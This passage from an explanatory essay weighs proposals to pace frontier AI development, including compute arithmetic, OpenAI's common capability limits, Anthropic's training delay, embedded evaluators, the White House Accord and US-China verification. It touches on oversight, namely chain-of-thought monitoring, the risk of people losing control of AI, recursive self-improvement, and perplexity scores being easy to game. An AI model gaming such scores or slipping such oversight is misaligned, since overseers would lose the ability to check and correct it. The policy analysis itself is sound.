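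Parrack, writing for the research group Forethought, is more optimistic still and bases the argument on the United States' 9-to-1 advantage over China in compute. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The speed-up is much smaller than the compute advantage because researchers can't split all their work into experiments that run at the same time. An American lab could therefore give up around 70% of its research compute and still match the Chinese lab's pace. Parrack suggests the United States might instead use twice as much compute for research as China, keep extending its lead, and put the rest into safety, security and deployment.

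If the United States only matched the compute China uses for research, it would have far more left for deployment. For example, if China had one unit of compute and the United States had nine, and each used half a unit for research, the United States would have 8.5 units left to China's 0.5, or 17 times as much. Parrack argues that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could put far more AI workers into its economy and armed forces.

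The two arguments differ on how much progress a lab loses in a slowdown, and the difference matters more the longer the slowdown lasts. In ChinaTalk's argument, quartering research compute delays a lab once, by about six and a half months, and the lab then advances at its old rate. Parrack's figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, so the same cut would halve the lab's speed for as long as it lasted. The lab would be six and a half months behind where it would have been after 13 months, and a full year behind after two years. A short slowdown looks tolerable either way, but a long one is much riskier if Parrack's relationship is right.

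By Parrack's figures, a Chinese lab's own research runs at 1 ÷ 1.9, or about 53%, of the American pace, so it should be falling steadily further behind. Yet Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind on average since 2023. Copying could explain this, and if it does, a follower with nothing new to copy might drop well below three-quarters speed. But perhaps Chinese labs do better research than one would expect from their chips, in which case they would hardly slow down. The United States might have to slow down to find out which explanation is right.

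Parrack considers the objections that China might pool its compute when America can't, that export controls might fail, and that America might lose its lead by accident. The first looks the most serious. If the largest Chinese lab has a quarter of its country's AI compute, an American lab with 3.5 times as much as that lab has slightly less than all of China's labs combined. A pooled Chinese project would match or beat any single American one, and America's 9-to-1 advantage would help only if American labs could pool their compute too.

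If America fell behind by accident, its compute should help it recover. An American lab three months behind would catch up in about three and a half months if it moved at 1.9 times China's speed. But Parrack's 1.9 ratio applies to labs with equally good models, and the leading lab would have better AI researchers. The American lab also might not have three and a half months if the Chinese lab were close to a decisive lead.

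Parrack's better argument is that a sprint may gain little. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, so a steadier pace might not have delayed it much. Going slower would also give labs time to protect what remained of their lead from theft.

### OpenAI's common limits

OpenAI's leaders proposed a different kind of restraint in November. When Jakub Pachocki published the company's perplexity scores, he also asked frontier labs to agree on limits that none would cross until people could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. An industry standard would set the first limit and state exactly what researchers had to achieve before any lab crossed it. His example of such an achievement was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

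Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman extended the idea to superintelligence. They want limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, because people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system. The limits would rise as safeguards improved and people became more capable. Altman called this "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI also complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and said that pausing its most capable models in September hurt its competitive position.

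A common limit hurts a leader much more than a speed limit does. Suppose the leader reaches the common limit seven months before anyone else, and the safety milestone needed to raise it takes another 12 months. Rivals that have accepted the limit catch up after seven months, and all the labs wait together for the remaining five. The lead is gone by the time the limit rises. If all the labs had instead slowed down by the same proportion, they would have stayed in the same order. The leader among Fudenberg and Koh's pacing firms also has to let its follower catch up.

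By then, a rival outside the agreement would be five months past the limit. So Amodei's ceiling applies again under the limits, and a leader can safely wait only while it is ahead of every rival that hasn't signed.

OpenAI's proposal would delay a lab close to a decisive lead. Its cap on how far AI may exceed human ability would also forbid many of the systems that could make the lead decisive, if labs kept to it. Altman and Brockman seem to accept this, since they say they want a competitive ecosystem and not a race with one winner. They would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. They haven't said how labs would compare their scores. This is an obvious obstacle, since Kaplan has argued that perplexity is easy to game.

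### What labs and governments had adopted by December

The embedded evaluators were the most solid achievement. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had employee-like access at Anthropic since mid-October. OpenAI promised to do the same and signed agreements with four assessors in November. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* praises both commitments but finds that the labs haven't delivered all the access they promised. Even a well-meaning lab has intellectual property to keep secret, and showing evaluators around is expensive and annoying.

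Anthropic went further on 30 November, 11 days after its shares started trading. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving over 100 more, and that it would extend the delay if its safeguards weren't good enough by January. Smaller-scale research continued throughout, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports.

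Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It is substantial compared with those leads, but looks small next to Anthropic's own acceleration. At the doubled pace that METR estimated, a company that made no progress for six weeks would still make about 21 months of progress, measured at its old pace, in a year.

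Anthropic is also testing a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making later models more capable, though it can use it for safety research. Amodei wants a law that makes the wait 60 to 90 days and lets an agency extend it. Suppose a lab finishes such a model every two months. A 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of capability research about a quarter of the time, and the lab could still use the previous one. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the lab would always do this research with a model at least one generation behind its newest. The 14-day wait is mostly a chance to practise, but the longer one could noticeably slow recursive self-improvement.

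The government's contribution was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with executives from six companies on 29 September. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company is to set up controls on its models, an internal team to check that they work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee all of it. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also doesn't create a common auditor or a single way of testing models.

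In December the companies agreed to deadlines, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They are to have internal teams and outside auditors by the end of the month and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, by which time the board committees should also have met. None of these steps limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord could still help with pacing later, since labs need auditors before they can trust each other's promises. The US government has also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

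The measures differ widely in what they would cost a leading lab.

| Measure | What a leader gives up | How anyone would check |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Some secrecy, including about its methods | Evaluators work inside the lab |
| Waiting period | Its newest model's help with capability research, for 14 days now or 60 to 90 under a law | Evaluators inspect records of how the lab uses the model |
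| Restricted research compute | Several months of lead, perhaps more if the restriction lasts | Inspectors see what the chips are running, since their number reveals little |
| OpenAI's common limits | Possibly its whole lead over labs that accept them | Labs compare scores, once they agree on how |
| White House Accord | No speed, but some freedom over internal controls | Each company hires its own auditor and reports to its own board |
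| Limits agreed with China | Anything from bioweapons work to all frontier development | Nobody has shown how to verify the stricter ones |

### Can labs police each other?

Amodei compares METR's staff to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish the banks, while METR can't punish anyone. Karpf also observes that Amodei was worried enough to write his essay but not to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

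The objection is fair, but it is a stronger objection to voluntary pacing than to evaluators. An evaluator can still tell rival labs and the public that a lab has broken a promise. The rivals could then stop pacing too, but that threat would do little to deter a lab about to gain a decisive lead. Such a lab would be deterred only if it feared a government that could stop it.

By November Amodei had reached a similar conclusion. Besides the waiting period and embedded evaluators, he asks for legally required risk assessments before training, internal use and release, testing by the government or licensed outsiders, and safety standards that rise with capability. Under his plan, officials could stop a company from training or using a model that failed. thezvi supports most of this but worries that companies could satisfy a legal reporting requirement without revealing much. Anthropic has already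 written one safety framework to comply with a California law while keeping a separate policy for its own decisions.

Legislation would also ease the antitrust problem. Competitors who agree to produce less, or more slowly, look like a cartel whatever their motives, and four consumers have already sued over an alleged agreement of this kind. If the law sets the pace of development, companies can obey it without making a deal with each other.

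It doesn't answer the suspicion that the leading labs want to protect themselves. Freedom Bunker reports a complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, that regulating labs with large legal teams will let them write the rules and shut out newcomers. Le Pogam adds that Amodei, who says much about aligning AI, doesn't discuss aligning the officials who could switch it off. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued decades ago that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit.

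Amodei's proposals would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. The burden would fall on challengers that get close to the leaders, and a well-funded challenger might find it easier to bear than Le Pogam suggests. The effect on competition also depends on the rule. A waiting period roughly preserves the leaders' positions, while a common limit lets other labs catch up. If Anthropic only wanted to entrench itself, it would have had little reason to delay its next model while Google kept releasing new ones.

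Other critics think the plan is far too weak. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Representative Greg Casar calls for a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to impose one. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. thezvi points out that this objection doesn't apply to a pause that includes everyone, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support one.

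### Washington and Beijing

Trump rejected the slowdown almost at once. He argued that the United States was ahead of China and had to stay there because "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). He also called fear of AI a hoax. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, nothing else would matter. If they are right about how much depends on winning, a country that slows down risks everything, and even a large danger of disaster may not justify slowing down. But neither man's claim about winning accounts for the possibility that the winner loses control of its AI.

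Trump's later signing of the accord doesn't contradict this, since the accord doesn't slow AI development. A pacing law would slow it, but Punto Informatico notes that Trump could veto such a law even if the new Democratic majority in Congress passed it.

The Chinese state-run newspaper *Global Times* saw the plan as an attempt to contain China. It accused Amodei of wanting "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). There is a good deal of truth in the charge, since Amodei says openly that he wants to keep China behind. To Beijing, a proposal that America slow down for safety while cutting China off from chips could easily look like a way for America to keep its lead with less effort. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react to the overwhelming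 advantage Amodei wants, and what the lead is supposed to be in, how large it should be and how long it should last.

The New Indian Express tests the plan against a game-theory paper from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The plan fits a case the paper calls "Subversion", in which the leader would pause but the laggard would use the pause to catch up. In the paper, this case ends when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, and reducing its chip supply doesn't end it. The newspaper complains that Amodei gives three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing. If the paper is right, evidence about the Hugging Face attack might do more to slow Chinese labs than another round of export controls. But the paper leaves out one purpose of chip controls, which is to slow a laggard that won't pause and so give the leader more time to be careful.

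Verification is the harder problem with China. The New Indian Express notes that the 1963 test ban treaty covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, because nobody could reliably detect those from a distance. SALT capped missiles that satellites could count, but satellites can't show what a data centre's chips are doing. An evaluator embedded in a lab could, but China would have to let foreign inspectors into its labs and America would have to accept Chinese ones. A speed limit might therefore work among American labs long before it worked between countries.

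### When a lead is large enough to spend

Amodei's plan assumes that Americans will eventually feel far enough ahead to slow down. Qian thinks they may never feel that way. American policy implies that a bigger lead is always better, and one way to get a bigger lead is to push American AI forward, if necessary through recursive self-improvement. A government that did this to feel safe enough to slow down would be taking the risk that slowing down is meant to reduce.

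Qian attributes much of the unease to Chinese advantages that matter less than people think. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power can't replace the advanced chips that Chinese labs lack. Famous researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China's surveillance data is also less of an advantage than it sounds, because labs in both countries train their models largely on the same, mostly Western, internet. None of these advantages is likely to let China overtake America during a slowdown, so they are poor reasons to refuse one.

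Wanting a bigger lead is still partly reasonable. If the follower keeps going at full speed, each extra month of lead allows one more month of safety work, so a government that plans to slow down should want as many months as it can get. Estimates of the gap also differ by several months, and nobody knows how quickly a follower would slow down without new models to copy. Qian's argument is strongest against people who ask for a larger lead but can't say what they would do with it, because a lead gives no extra time for safety work unless the leader uses it to slow down.

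The government could settle the question in advance, for instance by having American labs slow down whenever their measured lead over Chinese labs was above nine months and speed up again if it fell below four. Officials would still need to trust the measurement. The rule would also give Chinese labs a reason to hide their best models, because American labs would stay slow while their lead looked large.
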